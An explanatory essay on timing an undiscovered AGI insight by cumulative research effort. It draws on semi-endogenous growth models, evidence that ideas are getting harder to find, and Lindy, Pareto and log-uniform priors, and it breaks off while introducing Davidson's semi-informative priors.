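# Timing a missing AI breakthrough by research effort: the use of semi-endogenous growth models

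## Why some forecasts count research effort instead of years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Some AI researchers believe that present methods cannot produce AGI because they lack a "missing insight", an essential idea that nobody has yet found. Forecasters who accept that claim, even for the sake of argument, have to estimate when somebody will find it. One method borrows from growth economics, the study of why economies grow over the long run, and counts the research effort spent on the search instead of the years.

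### What might be missing

The present methods are the ones used to build large language models (LLMs). Developers first train the model to predict text in enormous collections of writing, which is called pre-training. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award in 2018 and left Meta in late 2025 to found the company AMI Labs, thinks this approach is a dead end. *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports that in a lecture on 1 April 2026 he named the missing piece as a world model, a system that predicts what state of the world would follow from the current state and an imagined action. A machine with a good world model could compare possible actions before taking them and pick the sequence that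 reaches its goal. At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that LLMs succeed "because language is easy", and that nobody has a domestic robot because the physical world is not easy (Fortune, 2026). *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports that he made the same argument in Seoul on 12 October, saying that AI proves theorems while robots struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do without training. LeCun said at Brown that, at the very best, the field might be convinced within five years that it was on a good path.

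Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks AI models are worse than people at learning. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and will probably have the better career. Models are like the first student, but even more so. Sutskever accepts that evolution prepared humans for vision and movement, but people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that humans have a better learning method, which proves that such a method is possible.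 He and Patel also discussed a related gap in continual learning. People keep acquiring skills on the job, whereas developers train a model and then release it more or less finished.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, made a similar complaint in a 2025 talk at the NeurIPS conference. The abstract (Chollet 2025, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*) states that large-scale pre-training "has plateaued on true generalization" and contrasts it with people's ability to learn new skills efficiently. The psychologist Gary Marcus has a similar view, and expects AGI to combine deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) with something else.

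These mostly describe abilities that AI lacks rather than the idea that would supply them. LeCun comes closest to naming such an idea, since AMI Labs is building a particular design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture. If that design works, the insight already exists and only needs to be developed. Sutskever says he has opinions about the underlying principle but declined to discuss them, remarking that people in the field no longer share all their ideas freely. An outsider therefore cannot be certain that an insight is still missing, because someone may have it and not have disclosed it.

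### The view that present methods suffice

The best evidence for the opposing view came just after Sutskever's interview. In the autumn of 2025, much of the industry believed that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would stay unreliable until someone solved continual learning or made some other architectural advance. Within about two months, programmers were handing whole projects to them. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, Rob Wiblin (2026) could find no progress on any of the supposed blockers that would explain the change. Wiblin attributes it to more data, computing power and reinforcement learning, which made an error at any single step less likely. Small gains in reliability per step compound over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without a mistake about 37%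 of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time.

Scores on Chollet's own tests have moved the same way. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games meant to measure how well a system adapts to something unfamiliar. When it was released in March 2026, humans could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a threefold gain from letting a model keep its earlier reasoning and condense it as it went along. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's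 *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. These gains weaken the case that the low scores in March showed a new paradigm was necessary. They bear less on LeCun's claim, because on-screen puzzle games require little knowledge of how physical objects behave.

At the September launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was not unreasonable to believe that the AGI era had begun. In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets this remark as a historical judgement rather than a measurement. OpenAI sells LLMs, while LeCun and Sutskever each run a company that investors have funded to try something different.

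Despite the evidence of progress, Wiblin considers the matter unsettled. AI may still lack, among other abilities, the capacity to learn from few examples, generalise far beyond its training data, and produce original insights. Wiblin also points to the gap between tidy tasks and messy ones. For example, Andon Labs put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The café did serve coffee, but the AI sometimes forgot to order any, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

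A forecast that assumes a missing insight therefore estimates the wait only for the case where present methods fall short. A forecaster who thinks those methods may be enough has to combine that estimate with another, usually earlier, date.

### Why the calendar is a poor clock

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander disputed the common inference that AGI must be far off if it requires a missing insight. His argument rests on Lindy's rule, the guess that a wait will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer, the network design behind LLMs, dates from 2017. Nine years had passed without another advance of that size, so the rule puts the median wait for the next one at nine more years, meaning it has a one-half chance of arriving by then. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates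 to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years.

The rule also gives a 25% chance that an advance the size of the transformer will arrive within about three years, and the same chance that one the size of deep learning will arrive within about five. Alexander emphasizes these shorter waits, which are as short as those in many forecasts that assume no new insight is needed. But the rule also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance will take more than 27 years.

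Lindy's rule, applied to calendar time, counts 2018 and 2026 as equal years of searching, even if many more people were working in 2026. Suppose two fields each begin with 100 researchers and work for ten years. One stays the same size, while the other grows smoothly, doubling every three years. Their effort can be measured in researcher-years, where one researcher-year is one researcher working for one year.

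| | Fixed field | Growing field |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers at the start | 100 | 100 |
| Researchers after ten years | 100 | about 1,010 |
| Researcher-years in the first decade | 1,000 | about 3,930 |
| Researcher-years in the second decade | 1,000 | about 39,600 |

Suppose that neither field has found its insight by the end of the first decade. A forecast based on years alone gives both the same median wait, ten more years. But the growing field has already put in almost four times as much effort as the fixed field. If each insight takes as much effort again as its field has already spent, the fixed field will need another ten years, while the growing field now has so many researchers that it will need only about 2.8.

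Research effort is the research input at a given time. It is easiest to picture as a number of researchers, but it can also be measured in money or computing power, and the choice can matter. When Patel pressed him on this point, Sutskever replied that new ideas have needed surprisingly little hardware. He said that AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used two graphics chips, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. That would favour counting researchers. Patel objected that the field accepted the transformer only after others had confirmed it with increasing amounts of computing power, and Sutskever agreed. Confirming an idea may therefore take much more computing power than coming up with it.

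### More searchers, harder ideas

If every researcher-year brought the same chance of success, a fast-growing field would find a missing insight sooner than a slower-growing one. But ideas may get harder to find, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and leave the difficult ones for their successors. Growth economists have found evidence of this pattern well outside AI. The wait for the insight therefore depends on how fast the number of researchers grows and how much less each of them may achieve.

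In the Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander answers the objection by arguing that the forces usually nearly cancel. Fields gain researchers as their problems get harder, so the time between advances stays roughly constant. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, and AI systems will increasingly do research themselves, so Alexander expects the next advance to come sooner than Lindy's rule implies. The post offers no measurements for this, and the intervals in its list of landmarks are not constant. The gap between the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010 is 43 years, while the later gaps are seven, five and two years. Progress may have sped up, or the recent entries may be smaller advances, some of which a list drawn up in 2060 would omit.

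Accumulated knowledge can also make research easier. Sutskever recalls that some people in the 1990s had good ideas about neural networks but could not run a demonstration large enough to convince anyone. Later researchers had computers powerful enough to do so. Because a field can use up its easy ideas while its tools improve, forecasters need to measure the net effect rather than assume it.

### Turning a search into a probability

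Nobody knows how much effort the insight requires, so the forecasts are given as probabilities. The hazard rate is the chance per year that someone finds the insight, given that nobody has found it yet. If 100 separate fields each have a hazard rate of 10%, about ten succeed in the first year. In the second year the rate applies to the 90 that remain, so about nine more succeed, and in the third year about eight. Half of the fields have succeeded after roughly six and a half years, which is the median wait. The average wait is longer, ten years, because a few fields take decades.

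A forecaster does not know the hazard rate and must start from a prior probability, a belief held before seeing any results. Suppose the insight is either easy to find, with a hazard rate of 20% a year, or hard, with a rate of 2%, and the forecaster initially considers the two equally likely. The chance of success in the first year is then 11%. If five years pass without success, the forecaster should lower the probability that the insight is easy to about 27%, because an easy insight would stay hidden that long only about one time in three, while a hard one would do so nine times in ten. The estimated hazard rate falls to just under 7%, even though the insight itself has not changed, because the failures are evidence that it was hard all along. Under Lindy's rule, which relies on the same reasoning, the longer a search has already failed, the longer one should expect it to continue.

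Growth in the field pushes the yearly chance of finding the insight back up. If 100 researchers have a 10% chance of finding it in a year, then 200 researchers of equal skill, working independently, have a 19% chance, which is slightly less than double because both halves of the group might find it in the same year. The gain could be even smaller, since researchers in a crowded field often try the same things.

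## How growth economics models the production of ideas

The pace of a search depends on how many people take part, how far they duplicate one another, and whether earlier discoveries help or hinder them. Growth economists combine all three in the idea production function, an equation for the rate at which research adds to knowledge:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

A is the stock of knowledge, or the level of technology in a field. Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually track something that ideas improve, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre of corn. For a whole economy they use total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given quantity of labour, machinery and other inputs. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A rises. L is research effort, here the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that converts effort into units of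 A.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for crowding, the overlap in researchers' work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the knowledge added in a year if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent φ (phi) measures the net effect of existing knowledge on new research. Better tools raise φ, and the exhaustion of easy ideas lowers it.

L is the total number of researchers, not the number per head of population, because any number of people can use the same idea at once. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021), Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who introduced this form of the equation, gives the example of a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same code, which somebody has to write only once.

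### What existing knowledge does to new research

Dividing the equation by A turns it into an equation for the growth rate of knowledge, the yearly addition as a share of what is already there:

(dA/dt)/A = δ L^λ A^(−β), where β = 1 − φ

The two versions are equivalent, and Jones writes that he switches between them in his papers. The second is convenient because β (beta) directly measures how fast proportional improvements get harder to find. Suppose that λ is 1, the number of researchers is constant, and A is initially growing at 2% a year. Its growth rate once it has doubled depends on φ.

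| φ | β | Growth rate of A after it has doubled | Researchers needed to restore 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | the same number |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4% | 1.4 times as many |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 2 times as many |
| −2 | 3 | 0.25% | 8 times as many |

Suppose research effort is constant. When φ is 1, doubling the stock of knowledge, A, doubles each researcher's productivity, so A grows at a constant percentage rate forever. When φ is between 0 and 1, past discoveries still help, and each year's addition to A is larger than the last. But the additions grow proportionally less than A does, so the growth rate falls. When φ is below 0, past discoveries make new ones harder, and each year's addition is smaller than the last.

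The leading growth models of the early 1990s, by Paul Romer, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman, and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, set φ to 1. The growth rate is then proportional to the number of researchers, so if that number rises exponentially, as it tends to in a growing population, the growth rate does too. *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones 1995) showed that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. Jones (2002) reports that the share of American workers doing research and development (R&D) tripled between 1950 and 1993. The models imply that growth should have at least tripled too, but American income per person kept growing at around 2% a year, as it had for most of the previous century.

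The prediction fits the evidence better over a longer period. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, notes that the economist Michael Kremer found accelerating growth in evidence going back to a million years BC, and over that period larger populations went with faster progress. But Kremer also found that a model with φ below 1 fits the same evidence, so the evidence is no reason to prefer the older models, which fail in the twentieth century.

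Jones fixed this by letting φ take any value below 1. Economists call the resulting models semi-endogenous. Research drives growth inside the model, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

### From cumulative effort to knowledge

The same equation shows why a forecaster might count effort instead of years. Dividing both sides by A^φ puts everything about knowledge on the left and everything about effort on the right:

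A^(−φ) dA/dt = δ L^λ

By the chain rule of calculus, the quantity A^β changes at the rate β A^(β−1) dA/dt. Since β − 1 equals −φ, that is just β times the left side. Therefore

d(A^β)/dt = β δ L^λ

Adding up both sides from the start of the search gives

A^β = A₀^β + β δ E

where A₀ is the knowledge that existed at the start and E is cumulative effort, the sum of L^λ over all the time since. As E grows, the early knowledge becomes negligible beside it, and what remains is

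A ≈ (β δ E)^(1/β)

The stock of knowledge is thus proportional to E^(1/β) if β is above zero. This formula does not include time, so two fields with the same δ, β and cumulative effort have reached the same level of knowledge, whether they took ten years or fifty. Doubling A takes 2^β times as much cumulative effort, which is 15% more if β is 0.2, twice as much if β is 1 and eight times as much if β is 3.

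When λ is 1, E is the number of researcher-years. When λ is below 1, the same number of researcher-years adds less to E if the work is done in a shorter period. With λ at 0.5, a hundred people working for one year contribute 10 units of effort, while ten people working for ten years contribute about 32.

If the number of researchers grows at a rate g, then L^λ grows at λg. The running total E soon grows at λg too, because in an exponentially growing field the recent years make up most of the total. A is proportional to E^(1/β), so it grows at λg/β. Jones obtains the same formula, with population growth in place of g. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research (r). It is the number of times A eventually doubles when research input doubles once.

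The fixed and growing fields from the previous section, which both began with 100 researchers, illustrate this. The number of researchers in the growing field doubles every three years, a continuous growth rate of about 23.1% a year. Suppose that λ is 1, β is 3, and both fields start with no knowledge.

| | Fixed field | Growing field |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years after 10 years | 1,000 | 3,930 |
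| Researcher-years after 20 years | 2,000 | 43,500 |
| Researcher-years after 30 years | 3,000 | 443,000 |
| Rise in A during the second decade | 26% | 123% |
| Rise in A during the third decade | 14% | 117% |

The formula predicts that knowledge growth in the growing field will settle at 23.1/3, or 7.7% a year, which compounds to 116% a decade. The field almost reaches that rate by the third decade. In the fixed field, growth keeps falling toward zero, and the tenth decade would raise A by less than 4%. If duplication lowered λ to 0.5, the growing field's long-run rate would halve, to about 3.9% a year.

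The size of a field affects the level of its knowledge but not its long-run growth. If the growing field had begun with 200 researchers, A would have been 26% higher at every date and would have grown just as fast. This holds for whole economies too, though they can adjust slowly. Jones considers an economy whose technology is growing at 2% a year but whose long-run rate is 1%. With β at 3, growth falls halfway to the long-run rate in about 14 years. With β at 0.2, that takes about 203 years, so in a field where ideas get harder to find only slowly, growth may not match the long-run formula within the lifetime of anyone alive today.

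Research effort can also outgrow the population for a long time. Jones estimates that since the 1950s, population growth has accounted for 0.3 percentage points of the roughly 2% annual growth in American income per person. The rising share of people doing research accounted for about 0.7 points, though that share cannot rise forever.

### Measuring how fast ideas get harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether β is zero, as the early models required. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If β were zero, research productivity would stay constant. Data on researchers are patchy, so for most fields they divided R&D spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the budget could pay for, so rising salaries don't count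 as extra effort.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper takes R&D spending from more than 35 multinational companies and uses each company's patents to estimate how much of it went to semiconductors. Chip density grew at about 35% a year between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity fell by about 7% a year.

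With λ at 1, research productivity equals δ A^(−β), so each 1% rise in A lowers it by about β%. Dividing the 7% annual decline in research productivity by the 35% annual growth in chip density gives a β of 0.2. Moore's law is a striking example of ideas getting harder to find, but they got harder unusually slowly relative to the progress made. Chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times.

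Research effort in the American economy as a whole has risen about twentyfold since the 1930s, while TFP growth has stayed level or fallen. Bloom and colleagues calculate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, and the data imply a β of about 3. For corn and soybeans, β is about 6 or 7. American yields of the main crops roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but keeping them rising took many times the original research effort.

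These numbers depend on the choice of wage measure. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less talented, and graduate wages would then understate how much a researcher of constant quality costs. The *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues 2019) therefore repeats the calculations twice, once adding 1% a year to wage growth and once using GDP per person in place of wages.

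| Measure of progress | Period | β with faster wage growth | β with GDP per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Chip density (Moore's law) | 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| TFP, semiconductor industry | 1975–2011 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TFP, agriculture (US research) | 1970–2007 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| TFP, agriculture (global research) | 1980–2010 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.4 | 3.7 to 6.3 |
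| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 2.9 to 5.5 | 2.8 to 5.3 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 2.6 to 5.7 | 2.4 to 5.6 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −1.7 to 1.8 | −1.8 to 1.6 |
| Firms listed on the stock market | three decades | 0.8 to 1.7 | 0.8 to 1.7 |

The ranges for crops come from counting research narrowly (better seeds) or broadly (adding crop protection). The range for firms comes from four measures of growth: sales, market value, employment and sales per employee. Changing the wages lowers the aggregate β slightly but doesn't change the overall pattern. The differences between fields are far larger and matter more to anyone applying the model to a new field such as AI.

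Cotton is an exception because its research productivity rose on the broad count. That makes β negative, and the derivation of A from E no longer applies. The economist Matt Clancy collects other exceptions in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. In medicine, a constant amount of research sometimes brought constant or increasing gains, mostly before 1990. Studies that repeated the firm analysis for Germany and China found declines, much steeper in China than in the United States. Within Japanese manufacturing, research productivity rose in some industries and fell in others, and the overall decline was not statistically significant. Clancy concludes that innovation tends to get harder, but that a field can be an exception for decades.

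All of these values for β also assume that λ is 1. When a technology grows at a steady rate, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so if λ were 0.5, most of the values would fall by about half. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting the equation, warns that scarce data and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the results highly uncertain.

### Whether percentages produce the result

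Some critics think Bloom and colleagues chose a standard that research was bound to fail. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* grants that ideas are getting harder to find when the paper compares percentage growth with the number of researchers, and then asks, "But why should that be the benchmark?" Clancy illustrates the problem with cooks who invent one new recipe a year. One more recipe is 10% growth when ten exist but 1% when a hundred exist, so by this measure research productivity has fallen by nine-tenths, although inventing a recipe is no harder than before.

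In the model's notation, the cooks have a φ of 0 and a β of 1, so β can be as high as 1 without any single addition becoming more difficult. Much of the evidence from listed firms, where β is close to 1, therefore does not show that additions are becoming more difficult. In the case of Moore's law, additions became easier rather than harder, since a chip researcher in 2014 added far more transistors to a chip each year than one in 1971.

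The objection does not explain a β of 3. At that value φ is about −2, and each researcher adds less to productivity even in absolute terms. It also doesn't explain the record of the drug industry, where Bloom and colleagues avoided percentages by counting the new drugs that American regulators approved. Approvals per researcher fell by a factor of 11 between 1970 and 2007, then recovered somewhat, and by 2014 were down by a factor of five from 1970. The count gives each new drug the same weight regardless of how many came before it, though it ignores how good each one is.

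Clancy also replies that the growth models under test do allow for constant additions, because they assume that a fixed quantity of research *resources* yields a fixed number of ideas. Those resources include computers, laboratories and libraries, which improve as the economy grows. The same number of researchers, with ever better equipment, should then sustain a constant percentage rate of growth, but they did not in most of the fields that Bloom and colleagues examined.

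The value of β depends on the units used to measure progress. If engineers tracked how many transistors fit along one edge of a chip instead of how many fit on its surface, the same history would give a β of 0.4 instead of 0.2, because the edge count is the square root of the surface count. A forecaster who borrows a β from another field therefore has to say what A stands for in the new one.

Researchers may also be pursuing goals that the chosen measure doesn't capture. A corn variety that resists pests saves money on pesticide even if it yields no more grain. Clancy accepts this but doubts that it explains the whole decline. Research on corn rose between sixfold and twentyfold, so the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for research productivity to have stayed constant.

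In *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, Alston and Pardey (2022) object that Bloom and colleagues divide each period's growth by the number of researchers at that time, even though research raises productivity gradually, over many years, and the knowledge it creates can lose its value. A fixed delay would make little difference if research effort grows at a steady rate, because effort grew just as fast ten years ago as it does today. The loss of value is a more serious problem. If pests overcome a crop's resistance, some researchers have to work just to keep yields where they are, and their number may grow with the stock of knowledge that needs maintaining. Progress per researcher would then fall even if new ideas were as easy to find as ever.

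### Ideas or markets

A 2025 article in the magazine Asterisk accepts that research effort has soared while productivity growth has not, but attributes this to markets. Crop yields depend on the varieties farmers actually grow. If seed companies kept inventing better varieties but farmers were slow to buy them, yields would stagnate, and the method of Bloom and colleagues would record a fall in research productivity.

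The main evidence comes from *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked American patents to census records of firms. They found that the average firm's ratio of patents to R&D spending was 50% higher than in 1977. The ratio varies too much for them to be sure it rose, but it has clearly not collapsed. To check that the newer patents were not trivial, they also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977. However, the average patent's stock market value fell.

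If firms invent as well as ever, something must stop inventions from raising productivity. The Asterisk article cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity was growing as fast as before, but less productive firms had been gaining market share from more productive ones. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the change to lagging firms failing to catch up with the leaders. The Asterisk article suggests market power, regulation and weaker financing as possible causes, without settling on one.

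A constant number of patents per dollar is easier to reconcile with Bloom and colleagues' findings than the article implies. If each patent adds a fixed amount to knowledge, a constant number of patents per researcher means that β is 1, and percentage growth per researcher still falls. The patent finding contradicts such a decline only if each patent raises productivity by a fixed percentage. Nobody has established which assumption is closer to the truth, and the number of patents also depends on how readily firms apply for them.

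The timing is another difficulty for the weak-competition explanation. The article sets out to explain a slowdown in productivity growth that began about fifty years ago, but Clancy points out that the effort needed to sustain growth has been rising since the 1930s, when the data begin. It is also harder to see how weak competition could make the same improvement in chip density take 18 times as many researchers.

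Economists disagree about whether the American economy has become better or worse at allocating its resources, and Jones says there is no firm answer. He cites one study that found allocation in manufacturing had worsened, though at least two-thirds of that decline may be measurement error. Another found that declining discrimination against women and Black Americans put talent to better use and added about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2010. If allocation did improve overall, ideas contributed less to growth than the TFP figures suggest, and research productivity fell faster than Bloom and colleagues estimated.

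If the markets explanation is even partly right, the aggregate β of about 3 overstates how quickly discovery itself gets harder. That would matter in a search for a missing AI insight, which would count as found even if nobody sold it.

### New fields for old ones

Alwyn Young's *Growth without scale effects* (1995) offered a different defence of the early growth models. Young accepted that research effort in the rich countries had risen while growth stagnated or declined, and proposed that the extra researchers had spread across more product lines. In models of this type, a larger economy supports more kinds of product. If the number of product lines doubles along with the number of researchers, each line has as many researchers as before and improves at the same rate. Research productivity then falls for the economy as a whole without falling in any single line.

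Jones showed that this depends on a coincidence, that product lines multiply exactly as fast as the population. If they multiply more slowly, each line gains researchers and growth accelerates, which brings back the original problem. If they multiply faster, each line loses researchers and its growth falls to zero. Bloom and colleagues also tested the idea more directly by studying individual lines such as corn and computer chips. They usually found β above zero there too, though these models require it to be zero within each line.

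A looser version of the argument does not need the coincidence. Every field may get harder as it matures, while new fields keep opening whose easy ideas have not yet been found. A study of corn alone would miss the move to newer fields. But figures for the whole economy include the gains from every new field, and those since the 1930s include the computer industry. Over that period the economy still needed about twenty times the research effort to grow no faster than before. New fields may have slowed the decline in research productivity, but they have not prevented it.

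New ideas may also come from combining old ones. Ten ingredients allow about a thousand combinations, and twenty allow about a million. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) shows that if the number of combinations researchers can try grows this quickly, economic growth can stay exponential even though outstanding ideas remain extremely rare. In that model, each discovery enlarges the pool in which researchers look for the next.

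An economy can keep growing by replacing one kind of discovery with another. Such substitution helps less in the search for a particular missing insight, because progress elsewhere is useful only if it supplies that insight or makes it easier to find. But AI research contains many approaches, and a neglected one could still have easy ideas left to find. In that case, a β estimated from the field's crowded areas would overstate how hard the search is.

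## From a stock of knowledge to the date of one unknown insight

The growth model describes gradual progress, such as the monthly rise in chip density, and its equation gives the level reached at any date. A missing insight, however, arrives all at once. To estimate when that will happen, forecasters assume that finding the insight takes a definite amount of effort. Nobody knows this amount in advance, so they assign probabilities to the possible amounts.

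### One threshold, many possible values

In a 2014 essay, the Oxford mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt discussed problems whose difficulty nobody can estimate even roughly, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture about prime numbers. Giving every child a laptop is also hard, but planners could work out what it would cost. Cotton-Barratt supposes that each problem has a threshold, D, and that a field solves the problem once it has spent D on it.

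If a forecaster knew D, the chance of success would jump from 0 to 100% when research effort reached that amount. When D is unknown, the chance rises in stages. Suppose a forecaster thinks an insight will take 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or 1,000,000 researcher-years, each equally likely. The chance that the field has found it is 50% by 10,000 researcher-years and 75% by 100,000. If the field reaches 10,000 without success, only the two larger amounts remain possible, each with a probability of 50%.

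Cotton-Barratt explains in a follow-up essay how many thresholds together can produce the smooth progress of the growth models. Suppose a field has as many problems with a difficulty between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000, and so on, and that the harder problems are no more valuable than the easier ones. Solving all the problems in each band takes about ten times as much effort as in the band before, but yields roughly the same benefit, so benefits grow with the logarithm of effort. If each solved problem raises A by a fixed percentage, the logarithm of A rises in proportion to the logarithm of E, as in the growth model.

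The smoothness disappears if one discovery matters far more than all the others. Cotton-Barratt leaves that case out of the follow-up and suggests treating it as a single problem of unknown difficulty. An insight that AI needs to reach AGI is such a discovery.

### A belief with no sense of scale

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, had already applied this sort of reasoning to AI. Benja Fallenstein was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, and Alex Mennen was a student at Berkeley. They tried to predict when people will have a clear idea of how much progress is still needed, rather than when AGI will arrive. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New Paper*, describes this as the point when AI "will start taxiing to the runway". That point is closer to the discovery of a missing insight than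 AGI is, because an insight could show researchers how to proceed long before they had built anything.

They described the wait with a Pareto distribution. If a search has already used effort z without success, the chance that it will still be unsuccessful when it has used a larger amount y is

(z/y)^a

The Pareto exponent, a, is the chance of success per unit rise in the natural logarithm of effort, for small rises. When a is 1, the search has a 50% chance of succeeding by the time effort has doubled and a 75% chance by the time it has quadrupled. When a is 0.5, those chances fall to 29% and 50%.

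With a at 1 and effort measured in years, this is exactly Lindy's rule.

Fallenstein and Mennen justify the power law above partly by dimensional analysis, which relies on the principle that an answer should not depend on the choice of units. A forecaster with no idea how long a search should take can compare a further wait only with the time already spent, so the forecast can depend only on the ratio of the two. The chance of failing while effort quadruples must therefore equal the chance of failing through one doubling multiplied by the chance of failing through another, and chances must multiply in the same way for every other ratio. Power laws are the only smooth formulas that meet this condition.

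They also derive the distribution from Laplace's rule of succession. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same each day, and that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After a search has failed N times, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(N + 2) chance of success. The chance that the next M attempts will all fail is (N + 1)/(N + M + 1), which for large numbers is almost exactly the Pareto formula with a at 1. The forecaster in the first section who wondered whether an insight was easy or hard reasoned the same way, but with two possible hazard rates instead of a continuous range.

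A Pareto distribution gives more weight to early and extremely late dates than a normal distribution with the same median. MIRI concluded from this that people should put much more emphasis on short-term strategies.

Cotton-Barratt considers the Pareto distribution a good starting point but has three reservations. The distribution implies a real chance of success at every moment, even when people can see that they are far from a solution. It also implies that every problem has a solution, and some do not. Finally, ignorance alone does not determine the parameter a, so he suggests estimating it from a broad class of solved problems.

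### Spreading belief evenly over orders of magnitude

Cotton-Barratt therefore looked for a method that people could use without committing to a particular exponent. He proposed a test for whether someone is truly ignorant of a problem's difficulty. There should be no amount X for which they are more than 30% confident that D lies between X and 10X. Anyone who passes has a belief that spans several orders of magnitude. If that belief is also fairly smooth, it is close to flat over any short stretch of a logarithmic scale.

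Cotton-Barratt approximates such a belief by making it completely flat between x, the smallest amount of effort that might be enough, and y, the largest that might be necessary. This is a log-uniform distribution. The chance of success before effort reaches z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

For example, suppose an insight might take anywhere from 1,000 to 10 million researcher-years, with a 25% chance that the required effort falls in each of the four tenfold steps in that range. The chance of success by 100,000 researcher-years is then log(100)/log(10,000), or 50%. As estimated before any research is done, every doubling of effort within the range adds 7.5 percentage points, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years or from 5 million to 10 million.

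If the field puts in 100,000 researcher-years without success, the forecaster rules out the lower half of the range and spreads the whole probability over the upper half. The next doubling then has a 15% chance of success. That chance rises to 30% after a million researcher-years without success, and to 100% after five million.

In Cotton-Barratt's notation, the chance of success from one more unit of effort is 1/(z ln(y/z)) under the log-uniform distribution and a/z under the Pareto. Both fall as effort accumulates. Near any point, the log-uniform distribution behaves like a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1/ln(y/z). In the example, this exponent is 0.22 at 100,000 researcher-years and 0.43 at a million. It rises only because the forecaster has set an upper limit, so if that limit is a guess, the growing optimism is also a guess. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless thinks people may find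 it easier to judge the width of a range than to pick an exponent directly.

### Davidson's argument from growth economics

Fallenstein and Mennen, and separately Cotton-Barratt, argue mainly from ignorance. Tom Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) adds a reason from the economics of research for measuring effort on a logarithmic scale. Davidson wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving.

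Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that AGI has not arrived, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do. To work out what this person should believe, Davidson divides the effort into trials. A trial is a fixed step of time, effort or compute that may produce AGI, and every trial has the same unknown chance of doing so, like each day in Laplace's sunrise problem. When he measures effort in researchers, he prefers to define a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years so far.

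He derives this choice from three premises:

- Knowledge in AI follows Jones's equation, dA/dt = δ L A^φ, with λ set to 1.
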